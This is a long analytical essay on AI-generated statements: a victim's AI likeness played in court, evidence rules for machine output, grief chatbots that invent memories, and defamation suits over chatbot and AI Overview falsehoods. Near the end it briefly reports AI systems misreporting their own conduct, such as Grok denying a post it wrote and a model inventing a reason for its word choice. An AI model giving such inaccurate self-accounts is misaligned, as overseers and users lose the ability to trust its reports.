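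The Federal Rules of Evidence call the neighbour the declarant, and define a declarant as "the person who made the statement", so a machine cannot be one. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the United States said that border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. Prosecutors produced a Google Earth image with a marker, labelled with GPS coordinates, that placed the arrest on the American side. The appeals court held that the marker was not hearsay, because the program had placed it automatically and no person had made the assertion. Anyone who doubted the marker's accuracy had to challenge it under other rules.

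This definition gives a sensible answer for Wales's script. Wales would be the declarant, because the software was not a person and Pelkey never made the statement.

The definition works less well when a machine supplies the content. Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in "Machine Testimony" (2017) that a jury that must trust a machine's output faces risks much like those of hearsay. A program may mislead by design or because it learned a bad rule from its data. It may also express a result ambiguously or analyse the facts wrongly. In a New York murder case, two programs that interpret DNA mixtures reached different conclusions from the same evidence.

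An oath would not make a program more careful, and nobody can judge its demeanour on the witness stand. Roth proposed checks that suit machines better, such as letting the defence access a program before trial and try other inputs, and disclosing the program's earlier results. In some cases the court could also hear from the people who built it.

Such tests would have been of little use on the Pelkey video, because the software generated none of its claims about him. They would matter if a family gave a model a victim's emails and text messages and had it write the statement. Melanie Foote of Kentucky's Department of Public Advocacy told Martinson she worried that judges would allow this without seeing how it differed from Wales's video. A defence lawyer could ask to run the same prompt a hundred times. If the model produced 40 pleas for mercy and 60 requests for a long sentence, the statement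 the family played in court would be poor evidence of what the victim would have wanted.

### Proposed Rule 707

Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee instead compares AI with an expert witness. Under the existing Rule 702, experts must show that they used enough data and reliable methods. But a lawyer might avoid this requirement by presenting a program's output through a witness who merely "pressed the button".

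Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap by applying the standards for expert testimony to machine output presented without an expert witness. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the proposal in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Some commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already seeing such evidence, especially in criminal cases.

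In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule and redrafted it for further study. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and it requires the party using the evidence to notify the other side. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

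Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Under his proposal, courts would exclude some AI statements and admit others, as they do with statements by absent people.

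Bellin's proposal also suggests a reply to Furman. Nobody can cross-examine a dead neighbour, just as nobody can cross-examine a model, and that is a reason to apply the hearsay rule to what the neighbour said. Courts could treat AI output the same way without deciding whether a model asserts anything, much as Bell proposes treating chatbots as if they were human testifiers.

### Why victims' statements escape most of these rules

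Neither reform would have kept Wales's video out. Arizona's courts have their own rules of evidence, and judges at sentencing can usually consider much more than a jury may hear at trial. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that even a jury deciding whether to impose a death sentence may hear about the victim and the family's loss.

Arizona gives victims particularly broad rights, and the close relatives of someone who was killed count as victims. Under a state statute, they speak "not as a witness". They don't have to disclose their statement in advance or submit to cross-examination, although both sides may respond to it. Gattuso told CBS News, in *Man murdered in 2021 "speaks" at killer's sentencing hearing*, that they can use any digital format. These rules let grieving people speak without facing a hostile lawyer, but they also meant that nobody asked Wales in court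 how she knew what her brother would have said.

The constitutional right to due process still applies. It requires a fair procedure, and a judge may not base a sentence on unreliable information. Horcasitas appealed on this ground.

### The appeal and the case for such videos

Because Lamm had not objected at the hearing, the appeals court could intervene only for fundamental error, a demanding standard. Horcasitas's new lawyer, Kristen Reller, argued that the video did not disclose who had written the words and that nobody had offered evidence that they reflected Pelkey's views. According to the Associated Press story in The Akron Legal News, she also said that the video gave the words an air of authenticity they would not have had if a relative had read them aloud. *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that the state and the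 family replied that the video was clearly credited as Wales's work. They also said that it was no different from other videos shown at sentencing hearings.

The three judges agreed with Reller. They compared the video with photographs of a police officer's children at his grave, from an earlier murder case. The Arizona Supreme Court had considered those photographs close to the limit of what was acceptable, but they recorded a real event. The Pelkey video showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister". The judges thought it removed the "interpretive distance" between what a family believes about a victim and what the victim says.

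In *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*, Brown (2026) summarises the judges' objection as being about attribution. They held that presenting Wales's imagined statements as coming directly from Pelkey made the video unreliable, but they did not object to the genuine footage of him in the same video. They couldn't say exactly how the video had affected the sentence, only that "there is no question it played a role".

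They also considered the notice at the start and concluded, "No disclaimer could cure that error." This may be too strong. The notice said that software had recreated Pelkey's face and voice, but not that his sister had written the lines, and a later line called the video "a true representation" of him. A careful listener could still have thought the family had assembled the speech from things Pelkey had said. An opening line such as "My sister wrote these words" would have made that mistake less likely. But Lang's reaction supports the court. He knew that the video was AI and showed Pelkey as the family saw him, yet he still talked about Pelkey's forgiveness as a fact.

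Before the ruling, several experts saw little wrong with the video. Maura Grossman, who studies AI in the courts at the University of Waterloo, told NPR that its impact was limited because the audience was a judge instead of a jury. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, thought a statement that honestly tries to represent a dead victim was probably "the least objectionable use of AI to create false videos". Gattuso compared the video with a slideshow. Libertarian Guide's *Should a Killer’s Victim Be Able to “Speak” at a Sentencing* similarly argues that victim statements exist partly to show a judge that the dead person was a unique human being, and that an AI likeness is only a further step beyond the technologies families already use for this.

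The video also helped the family. Wales's 14-year-old son thanked her and said he had needed to hear from his uncle "one last time". Renée Williams, who heads the National Center for Victims of Crime, told Martinson that healing is a more important purpose of these statements than influencing the sentence. But Wales told Gault that she had intended to sway the judge. A relative is entitled to try this, but it then matters more that what she presents is reliable.

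The slideshow comparison is weak because, as the appeals court reasoned, a photograph of Pelkey on a church mission shows something he did, while the video showed him responding to an event that killed him. Another family could use the same method to have a victim demand the harshest possible sentence. Foote added that Pelkey could not consent to this use of his face, and that software may add a tone or expression that was never his. Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, recommended that families disclose such videos in advance so that the defence can object. This would have helped Lamm, but the court still would not have known what Pelkey would have felt.

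The ruling restricts families less than it may seem, because Wales may still tell the court everything she knows about her brother. She told Gault she was prepared to read the script aloud herself at the new hearing. "Chris's sentiment does not change," she said. "The delivery method will." A lawyer has warned the family that using AI again could lead to another appeal. Lang is due to rehear the case, but there was no firm date as of early October. The published opinion guides trial courts in Arizona but does not bind courts in other states.

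### Whose statement the judge heard

Through her introduction and script, Wales asserted that her brother had believed in forgiveness and would have spoken to his killer in roughly the way the video shows. Pelkey himself asserted nothing in the video. Nobody forgave Horcasitas on Pelkey's behalf, because only Pelkey could have done that.

A listener could reasonably conclude that Pelkey had been a forgiving man, especially since his sister attributed to him a generosity she did not feel herself. The video was much weaker evidence of how he would have felt about this crime. However lifelike the face and voice were, the video was no stronger as evidence than his sister's word.

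Wales has to answer for the script, and she has done so by explaining publicly what she knew, what she guessed and what she left out. She shares responsibility for the likeness with the two men who made it. Lang was responsible for deciding how much weight to give the statement, and he mistakenly attributed it to Pelkey even though he had heard Wales introduce it.

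## Chatbots that speak as dead relatives

Stacey Wales wrote every line that her brother's likeness spoke in court, so she could say afterwards which parts she knew and which she had guessed. People who talk to a chatbot that simulates a dead relative usually have nobody to ask which parts are true. A 29-year-old woman in China showed an old photo to a chatbot that spoke as her grandmother. It replied that the day had been very windy and added, "I told you to wear your scarf, but you didn't want to." It said that the woman had wrapped the scarf around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not remember this, and wondered whether the chatbot had invented the memory or she "just forgot."

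### Interviews with 26 users

She was one of 26 people whom Li and Lan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, interviewed for *Remember You*. The researchers recruited them from discussions of digital mourning on Chinese social media and required each to have talked to a simulation of a dead person for at least a month. Half the simulations were of grandparents and seven were of parents. The others included a boyfriend, a teacher and a celebrity. Seventeen people used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot.

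The interviews showed that users did a lot to shape the character. The woman in the scarf story told the chatbot about her grandmother's illnesses and youthful regrets but left out anything the family would consider shameful. A young man supplied his dead friend's favourite phrases. When a simulated father sounded wrong, his daughter told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." When another user's simulated uncle kept forgetting things, the user attributed it to his uncle's age.

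Users also thought the conversations had affected their memories. A 19-year-old said her vague memories of her grandmother had become stronger. The woman who corrected her simulated father said she was gradually forgetting how stern he had been, because she didn't want him to become like that. Li and Lan describe memories first growing stronger, then becoming idealised, and finally mixing with events the chatbot made up.

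The evidence for the last stage is weak. Li and Lan relied on what users told them and did not test anyone's memory, and the woman with the scarf doubted the story instead of adopting it. People who had kept using such a chatbot for a month were also more likely than most mourners to have found it helpful.

### How a chatbot comes to remember a windy day

To simulate a dead person, someone first collects material such as text messages, recordings and relatives' recollections. The simplest method is to type a description of the person and some of their typical phrases into an ordinary chatbot. A company can also train a model further on the person's messages or have it look up passages in them, and separate software can clone the voice.

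Some services only play back what a person recorded. One example in *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots* (Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026) is HereAfter AI, which lets people record stories about their lives and later finds the one that best fits a relative's question. A system built on a language model instead writes a new reply each time, which can go well beyond the source material.

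If the notes on a grandmother say that she was affectionate and fussed about warm clothes, and a user uploads a photo without saying what happened that day, the model still has to reply. In the letters, novels and family stories it learned from, a grandmother who looks at an old photo tends to tell an anecdote about it. An anecdote about a scolding over a scarf would fit the notes well. Li and Lan do not say what the real photo showed. If it showed the grandmother in a scarf, the chatbot may have got the scarf right and invented the rest.

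Kozlovski and colleagues think developers can reduce such inventions but not eliminate them. Linking each answer to a document helps, but it shows only that a text supports the answer, not that the dead person would have given it. The procedure is also partly random, so the same question can produce a different anecdote on another day.

More data would not solve every problem. Kozlovski and colleagues imagine Anne Clark, who dies in 2040 after spending her last years recording interviews for a simulation of herself. Suppose her grandson asks it whether to take a job abroad. Kozlovski and colleagues argue, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that a person's reasons and values often permit several options equally. If Anne's values permit either answer, even a perfect record of her values cannot show which one she would have chosen. The simulation will still give one, and if its earlier answers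 influence later ones, the character may gradually become less like Anne.

### A witness who was not there

A good simulation of Ellen could infer her opinion of the death penalty from her other opinions, but no one could infer from a grandmother's character whether a particular afternoon was windy. "I told you to wear your scarf" presents the speaker as someone who was there and remembers.

If the real grandmother had said it, her granddaughter would have had a good reason to believe it. We rely on older relatives for much of what we know about our own childhoods, and we don't usually reject a grandmother's story just because we were too young to remember the day. The chatbot's sentence can seem to deserve the same trust, but it isn't based on any memory of the day. The granddaughter is the only other witness in the story, and her failure to remember the event is weak evidence that it didn't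 happen.

Users can also easily mistake repetition for confirmation. Li and Lan point out that the chatbot keeps repeating the memories users typed in, which strengthens those memories more than others. If a woman writes that her grandmother sang while cooking, and the simulated grandmother later mentions singing in the kitchen, the woman is hearing her own recollection repeated. If she takes this as confirmation, she is like the man in Ludwig Wittgenstein's example who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. Hearing the memory in her grandmother's voice would make the mistake easier to make.

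This also makes it less useful to check a source against what we already know. Suppose a chatbot makes twenty statements about the past, and the user knows that eighteen are correct. If those eighteen came from the user's own notes, they show only that the system can repeat what it was given, so the user has very little reason to trust the two new ones.

### Mnemonic distortion

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, warned of "mnemonic distortion" in a paper published in November 2026. This occurs when a chatbot's misrepresentations of a dead person become part of someone's memory of that person, "reshaping or, at worst, replacing" what was there (quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That*, 2026).

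Ward compares the user to someone reading a biography of an author they know well. Much of it matches what they already know, so they accept the new parts too, and their picture of the author changes. If some of the new parts are invented, the reader can't tell from the page. A simulated relative likewise delivers quotations, guesses and inventions in the same voice. Ward calls this "boundary conflation" and thinks that grief and people's tendency to overestimate the accuracy of language models make it harder to deal with.

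Ward accepts that memory is unreliable even without chatbots. A brother's version of a family holiday can change how his sister remembers it, and so can imagining what their father would have said about it. But the sister can ask her brother how he knows, and when she imagines her father's reaction, she knows she is imagining it. The chatbot's user did not make up the new detail and can't easily check it. Ward doesn't think distortion is inevitable, and believes the risk depends on how developers design these systems.

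Experiments on other subjects make the danger plausible. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 200 people watched a video of a crime and some then answered questions from a chatbot, including five misleading ones. The chatbot misled people in 36.4% of their responses and produced 1.7 times as many false memories as a written survey. The number of false memories had not fallen a week later.

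Text can be more effective than pictures at creating false memories. *Face/Off*, a paper on deepfakes of films, describes an earlier experiment that tried to convince people they had taken a hot-air balloon ride as children. Misleading text gave 80% of its readers a false memory, compared with 50% for a doctored photo. The paper suggests that text may work better because readers have to imagine the scene. The granddaughter also had to imagine the scene in the scarf story.

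Neither experiment involved mourners or a simulated relative. A grandmother's voice might be more persuasive than an interviewer's, but the user knows it is simulated and may be more careful.

### When a reply only has to feel right

Many users may care more about whether a reply feels right than whether it is correct. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found this among the participants in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, 16 people who chatted for about twenty minutes each with two simulations of someone they had lost. One simulation spoke as the dead person and the other spoke about them in the third person. A man lost interest in his simulated stepfather after one greeting the real man would never have used, although the chatbot had got the stepfather's background right. A woman noticed that her grandmother would have called her "mija" but would not have used the chatbot's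 other Spanish endearments.

Switching to a third-person narrator did not keep participants at a distance. Several addressed the narrator as "grandma" or "grandpa" as soon as it had introduced itself. One said that she did not see the chatbot as a person, "but I still say 'you.'"

The experiment probably made facts seem less important than they are. The researchers had only a short description of each dead person, so the simulations had few facts to get wrong, and each participant took part in a single session. In *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support*, an interview study, one participant said a simulation that differed greatly from their memories would seem "ridiculous". Li and Lan found that wrong details about the past could abruptly remind users that they were talking to software. But a good likeness is not always enough. Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos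 describe a woman whose simulated mother had the right voice and face but lacked her mother's "quirks and foibles".

These findings are compatible, because users can notice only mistakes about things they already know. The wrong greeting was easy to catch. The scarf story sounded like one a grandmother would tell and contradicted nothing her granddaughter remembered, so the granddaughter had no way to catch it while talking. Users who judge replies by whether they feel right will catch errors of style much more reliably than invented events.

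### If it is only pretence

According to Undark (2024), researchers who interviewed users of such chatbots found that the users knew they were talking to a chatbot and suspended their disbelief. One woman in the Fudan study had felt guilty since her grandmother's last illness, when she had thought death might be better for her grandmother. Talking to the simulation felt like being forgiven. "I know it is not real," she said, but it made her feel better.

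Mallory's account of chatbots as props in a game of make-believe fits the granddaughter well. Only her grandmother could have forgiven her, but she can find relief in acting out the conversation, as she might in writing her grandmother a letter. If the exchange is a pretence, it seems pedantic to complain that the chatbot's sentences are false. A writer for Sixth Tone who has collected cases for a year lists saying a final farewell, confessing and finding companionship among the reasons people use these chatbots, and none of these three requires accurate information about the past.

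Ward replies that users who want only closeness still get new content. A man who asks his simulated father about the day's news comes away with an idea of what his father would have thought, even if he wasn't looking for one.

Pretending also works best when the participants know what is pretend. A theatre audience knows that the actor who played Caesar is still alive. But a conversation with a simulated grandmother mixes make-believe with real events, often in the same sentence, and the user may not know which is which. The granddaughter could have treated the "I" as pretence and still wondered whether the story about the scarf was true, because it was about her real past. Even if she fully understood the pretence, she might later remember the story, forget where she had heard it, and be left with a false memory.

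### Whether the relationship continues

Companies sometimes promise more than pretence. *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* (Campbell, Liu and Nyholm, 2025) reports that the company You, Only Virtual tells customers that "you never have to say goodbye". If that were literally true, then when the chatbot says "I remember", the speaker might be the relative who was there.

Campbell and colleagues use the film *Swan Song* to test whether a copy of a person can continue that person's relationships. In the film, a dying man called Cameron secretly arranges for a clone with all his memories to take his place. His wife, Poppy, notices nothing. Campbell and colleagues argue that she has nevertheless begun a new relationship with someone else. This would be clearest if doctors later cured Cameron and he lived on in isolation, because he and the clone would then obviously be two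 people. If even a perfect copy can't continue a relationship, a chatbot can't either.

They also argue that a chatbot could not be the dead person because it has no mental states with real content. The newer experiments on what models plan and represent make that premise less certain. But the argument from the clone doesn't depend on it, because the clone thinks and feels and Poppy's relationship with him is still a new one.

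But the clone would be a much better witness than the chatbot. When he told Poppy about their wedding, his words would depend on memories that Cameron formed by being there. The simulated grandmother's words depend only on what people wrote down and what grandmothers generally say. The chatbot can't even report on its own day. Campbell and colleagues note that if a user asks what it has been doing, it may answer that it has been baking blueberry muffins, because the real person might have said so.

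They allow that a relationship with a dead person can continue, as when a widow visits a grave or keeps up a family tradition, and that talking to a chatbot might help sustain it. Krueger and Osler (2022), in *Communing with the Dead Online*, also think chatbots may help some people grieve. A photograph can help in the same way, though no one thinks it has spoken.

### Writing in a dead teacher's name

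People wrote as the dead long before chatbots. Scholars call ancient works written under a false name "pseudepigrapha", and many bear the name of a revered teacher. *Speaking for the Dead* (2026), a conference paper, compares them with simulations of dead people that address an audience. It argues that in both cases a community makes new speech from what a dead person left behind and then accepts that speech as meaningful.

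Ancient audiences judged such writings differently. The philosopher Iamblichus, writing around the year 300, praised the followers of Pythagoras for crediting their discoveries to him instead of seeking fame. A reader who knew this custom could take "Pythagoras" on a book as the name of a school. But about a century earlier, the Christian writer Tertullian reported that a priest in Asia Minor had lost his post after admitting that he wrote a work circulated under the apostle Paul's name, though he said he had done it out of love for Paul. Historians disagree about how often readers understood such names as a convention. Bart Ehrman argues in *Forgery and Counterforgery* (2013) that ancient critics generally regarded the practice as deceit.

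Whether a false name matters also depends on what the text is for. The *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese philosophy, bears the name of Zhuang Zhou, though most scholars think that several people wrote it. IAI's *Chinese philosophy's case against preserving the dead using AI* sets the question of authorship aside to focus on the book's philosophy. That is reasonable, since readers can judge an argument, or advice such as "Dress warmly when it's windy", without knowing who it came from. But a claimed memory, such as "I told you to wear your scarf", is worth believing only if it comes, directly or indirectly, from someone who was there.

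The nineteenth-century Spiritualists are closer to the chatbots in this respect. Mediums passed on messages from the dead to grieving relatives, who often took a detail about the family as proof that the message was genuine. Sceptics suspected that the medium had learned the detail from the relatives. The Fudan users know they supplied the details, which should protect them from this mistake if they remember which details they supplied.

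Imagined interviews with the dead are an openly fictional version of the practice. Henrickson (2023) quotes Dan Crowe, who edited a book of them, as saying "We want the dead to give us information". People can evidently want this even when they know the interview is invented. But such books have human authors, whom readers can ask where a claim came from. The books are also public, so other people can compare them with what the dead person wrote. A private chat with a chatbot has one reader and may contain a story that appears nowhere else.

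### Consent given before death

Anne Clark agreed to her simulation and helped make it. If it plays a recording in which she says she met her husband at a bus stop, that is her testimony, just as it would be in a letter her family opened after her funeral. But playback can still mislead. If her grandson asks whether she was proud of him, and the system plays a recording of her saying "Of course I was" about her daughter, it presents her words as an answer she never gave.

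As with Baldeo's clone, her permission might also cover a new sentence that only restates one of her stories, but not a memory the model invents.

A person might be happy for relatives to read her diary after her death, but not for an AI to use it to make new statements in her name, as Spitale and Germani (2025) point out in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*. They want such systems to require consent both from the person while she is alive and from the survivors who will use them. This would answer the complaint that a simulation exploits someone who never agreed to it, but it would not make every sentence the simulation produces her assertion.

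Unlike the living owner of a clone, Anne can't confirm or take back what the chatbot says, and her silence doesn't mean she accepts it. The law treats death as a limit on delegation for similar reasons. A power of attorney ends when the person who granted it dies. A will takes effect after death, but its author settled the wording while she could still change it.

### Who can correct the dead

Spitale and Germani mention giving families a veto over what a simulation says. This would help if a chatbot accused a dead man of something his children knew he didn't do. But relatives can veto only what they recognise as false, and perhaps nobody alive knows whether a girl once refused to wear a scarf.

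Relatives also have their own reasons for preferring one version of a person. The daughter who corrected her simulated father was content to forget his sternness. A brother who remembered it better might want the simulation to be stern, and neither could ask their father. Kozlovski and colleagues note that nobody has settled who should look after such a simulation, and that the company controls the model whatever the family decides. An update to the model could suddenly change how the simulated person speaks.

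A better design would show where each statement came from. The chatbot could mark one sentence as a quotation from a letter and another as a guess, or decline to describe events that its material doesn't mention. Some users would dislike this because it would interrupt the conversation. They could instead check a surprising story afterwards by asking an older relative or generating the reply again. If the second reply explains the same photo with a story about a lost umbrella, the first story was probably invented. But a second story about the scarf would prove little, because the model may be likely to generate one even if it isn't true.

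### Who told her about the scarf

Her grandmother did not tell her the story about the scarf, and she herself had only shown the chatbot a photo. If the chatbot asserted anything, it did so while playing a part she had given it. The company that ran the chatbot had no view about the scarf. She can conclude that the story suits the grandmother she described, but that gives her no reason to think it happened.

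As the prompter, she is responsible for how she set up the character, but the operator is responsible for a service that presents invented memories in the same way as real ones. A company that promises customers they need never say goodbye must also defend that promise as its own claim. If she later tells her children about the windy afternoon as something that happened, she will be asserting it herself, and she ought to tell them that she heard it from a chatbot.

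## Court rulings on when a model's output is the company's own statement

The invented story about the scarf damaged nobody's reputation, so no court had to decide whose statement it was. When a model falsely accuses a real person or business of fraud, the victim may well sue, and a judge then has to decide whether the company that runs the model is legally responsible for the accusation. In the leading cases, the systems wrote in their own voice rather than role-playing, usually in reply to ordinary questions.

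### An airline that disowned its chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after his flight, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*). A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ruled that the airline was as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website.

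The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It ordered the airline to compensate the customer for negligent misrepresentation, giving someone false information without taking reasonable care. It did not have to find that the chatbot had made a contract, or that anyone at Air Canada had asserted anything about his fare.

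Air Canada sets its own fares and could easily have checked what its chatbot told people about them. Responsibility is harder to assign when a general-purpose system makes a claim about a stranger.

### Two German rulings against the operator

On August 6, 2025, Grok posted a reply in German to a user on X, listing organisations as heavily dependent on state funding, including Campact, an association that runs political campaigns. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. On September 23, the Hamburg regional court issued an interim order forbidding xAI to repeat the claim, under threat of a fine of up to €250,000 (LG Hamburg, 2025).

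xAI had a chance to defend the claim and said nothing, so the court treated it as untrue. Its reasons for attributing the post to xAI take up only a few sentences. The average reader would take the post as a statement of fact. It made no difference that an AI had written it, because Grok described its own answers as based on facts, and users would therefore give them particular weight. xAI ran the account and had, at the very least, made the words its own by presenting them there. This is close to endorsement, except that nobody at xAI needed to have read the post.

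In Munich, Google did defend itself, and the court had to explain its reasoning in more detail. In January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. Above the results, Google showed an AI Overview, a summary that a language model writes from web pages. It began, in German, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 … is known for dubious business practices," and went on to describe subscription traps. The model had apparently confused the publisher with other companies. One source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

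Google argued that it was only displaying information from other people's websites, and so had to act only if someone alerted it to an obvious violation. LG München I (2026) rejected this argument on May 28. The court observed that the overview answered the query in its own words, starting with "Yes", and organised the answer in a way that none of the web pages did. More importantly, the overview made claims that none of the linked pages made, such as a connection between the publisher and another company, so Google could not have been passing these claims on for anyone else.

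Google also controlled the system. It had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence the algorithms, so the court refused to apply the lenient rules that protect search engines. Germany's highest civil court had held in 2018 that nobody can reasonably expect a search engine to vet every page it links to, because it has no contact with the pages' authors and people could not use the internet without search engines. But Google could compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anyone, and people can find things on the internet without overviews.

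Google's lawyers replied that users can check the links and know not to trust AI text blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this principle to newspapers, which can be liable for a front-page headline that makes a complete claim, even if the article inside gives a different account. The overview was also complete in itself and gave readers no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

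The court also considered whom the publisher could sue if Google were not responsible. The publisher could not sue the websites, because they had never made the claims. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, the publisher would have nobody to sue over a claim that took some research to disprove. This is an equally good reason to hold Google liable whether or not anyone asserted the claims.

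The ruling may be narrower than it sounds. The court suggested that a duty to check might arise only once someone complains. It did not have to decide this, because the publisher had complained twice and Google still had not compared the overview with its sources. The court also ordered Google only to stop, which requires no fault under German law, while a claim for damages generally does.

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) described the same product in nearly the opposite way. A perfume distributor wanted to stop Google's AI from listing cheap imitations of its brands, and the court refused. It held that a reasonably attentive user sees an overview as a new format for search results. In its view, Google does not adopt or steer the content, because the content depends on what other people have published.

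The two rulings can both stand. The Berlin court was applying trademark law, so it had to decide whether Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication, and websites had in fact recommended the imitations. Its reasoning would not have helped Google in Munich, where no website had made the most damaging claims. But the courts do disagree about control, since the Munich judges considered who can change the system and the Berlin judges considered what determines a particular answer. Google can redesign its overviews even though nobody there chose the words about the publisher, and that ability matters more if the aim is to prevent the next false overview.

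All three German decisions are first-instance rulings in interim proceedings, and higher courts could still disagree. *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the status of the Hamburg order as unknown. The published Munich judgment records no appeal, but it would not show one that Google filed later.

### The American cases

In the United States, a defamation plaintiff must generally show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about him to someone else and was at fault, and that the statement harmed him. As of October 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Dataconomy's *Google says Robby Starbuck induced AI hallucinations in defamation case* (2025).

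In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist called Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. The lawsuit was real but contained no such accusation. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the Georgia court asked whether readers could have "reasonably understood" the output as describing actual facts about Walters, and held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not.

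Much of this depended on what Riehl knew. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's guide *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the document he had linked to, and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms of use also warned of errors. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had a copy of the real complaint. Within about ninety minutes, he worked out that the accusation was false.

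The court gave two other reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favour. It found no evidence of fault, since releasing a model that sometimes invents things was not negligent in itself, and Walters testified that he had suffered no actual damages. OpenAI could therefore win whether or not ChatGPT's words counted as its own statement.

A pending case in Minnesota is much more like the Munich one. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is suing Google over a false claim in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general had sued Wolf River. Quinn Emanuel note that the claim appeared next to cited sources, which made it seem reliable, and that customers cancelled contracts.

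The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is also suing Google. His complaint lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced about him between August and October 2025. They included accusations of sexual assault, a claim that he had been convicted of assault, and a story that he had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true. Starbuck had complained publicly about its AI since December 2023, and Google's legal department received two letters from him shortly before the first of the 22 statements.

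On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this early stage, a Delaware judge must accept the factual allegations in the complaint and ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Google had assumed for its motion that AI output can be defamatory, so the judge did not decide whether it can be.

Because Starbuck is a public figure, he must prove actual malice, meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored whether they were true. His evidence includes output in which the AI allegedly described itself as having a "deliberate, engineered" bias against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Other output allegedly put the number of users it had given false information about him at 2,843,917. Adams called the theory of deliberate bias "sensational" but would not reject it before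 the two sides had exchanged evidence.

The AI's admissions are weak evidence. Grok denied having written its own post about Epstein, and in Jack Lindsey's experiment, a model made up a reason for using a word that he had inserted. A chatbot asked why it keeps making false accusations can produce a plausible explanation without access to the real cause. The suspiciously precise number of users may be another invention. The letters could be much better evidence. If they identified the same accusations, they could show that particular people at Google knew about the problem and let it continue.

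### What a disclaimer can do

A Google spokesperson, quoted in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, called hallucinations a known issue "which we disclose and work hard to minimize". Google argued in Delaware that its warnings made it unreasonable to rely on the statements about Starbuck. Adams deferred the question because nobody had yet established what the warnings said, how prominent they were, or who saw them.

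A warning is more useful when it concerns a particular answer. Riehl had good reason to doubt ChatGPT's summary of his document because it followed a message that ChatGPT could not open the document. A general warning in the terms of use that any answer might be wrong gives the reader no reason to doubt one answer more than another. In the Hamburg case, by contrast, Grok's description of its answers as fact-based made them seem more reliable.

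People can admit that they make mistakes and still assert things. Someone who says "I'm often wrong, but the accountant stole the money" has still accused the accountant. The admission may lead some listeners to check the claim, but it doesn't protect the accountant from those who don't. Relying on a warning in the terms of use can also seem unfair to the victim. Walters had not asked ChatGPT anything or agreed to bear the risk of its errors, whatever Riehl had agreed to as a user.

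### When the user induced the statement

Google also argues that Starbuck caused the statements himself. It accuses him of "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations" and complains that he has not disclosed his exact prompts, Dataconomy reports. Starbuck's lawyer called the argument "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming" (Brittain, 2025, *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*). Adams declined to assume that Starbuck had manipulated the system.

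Even if he had, the statements would not necessarily be his. An interviewer who provokes a minister into insulting a colleague has helped to cause the insult, but the minister made it. If Starbuck had typed out an accusation and told the model to repeat it, he would be the author, and the model would have done little more than copy it. A leading question such as "What crimes has Starbuck committed?" falls between these cases, because the user presupposes that there were crimes but the system supplies the offence, the date and the fictitious source. The Munich court held Google responsible for the answer even though the search query had practically asked about a scam.

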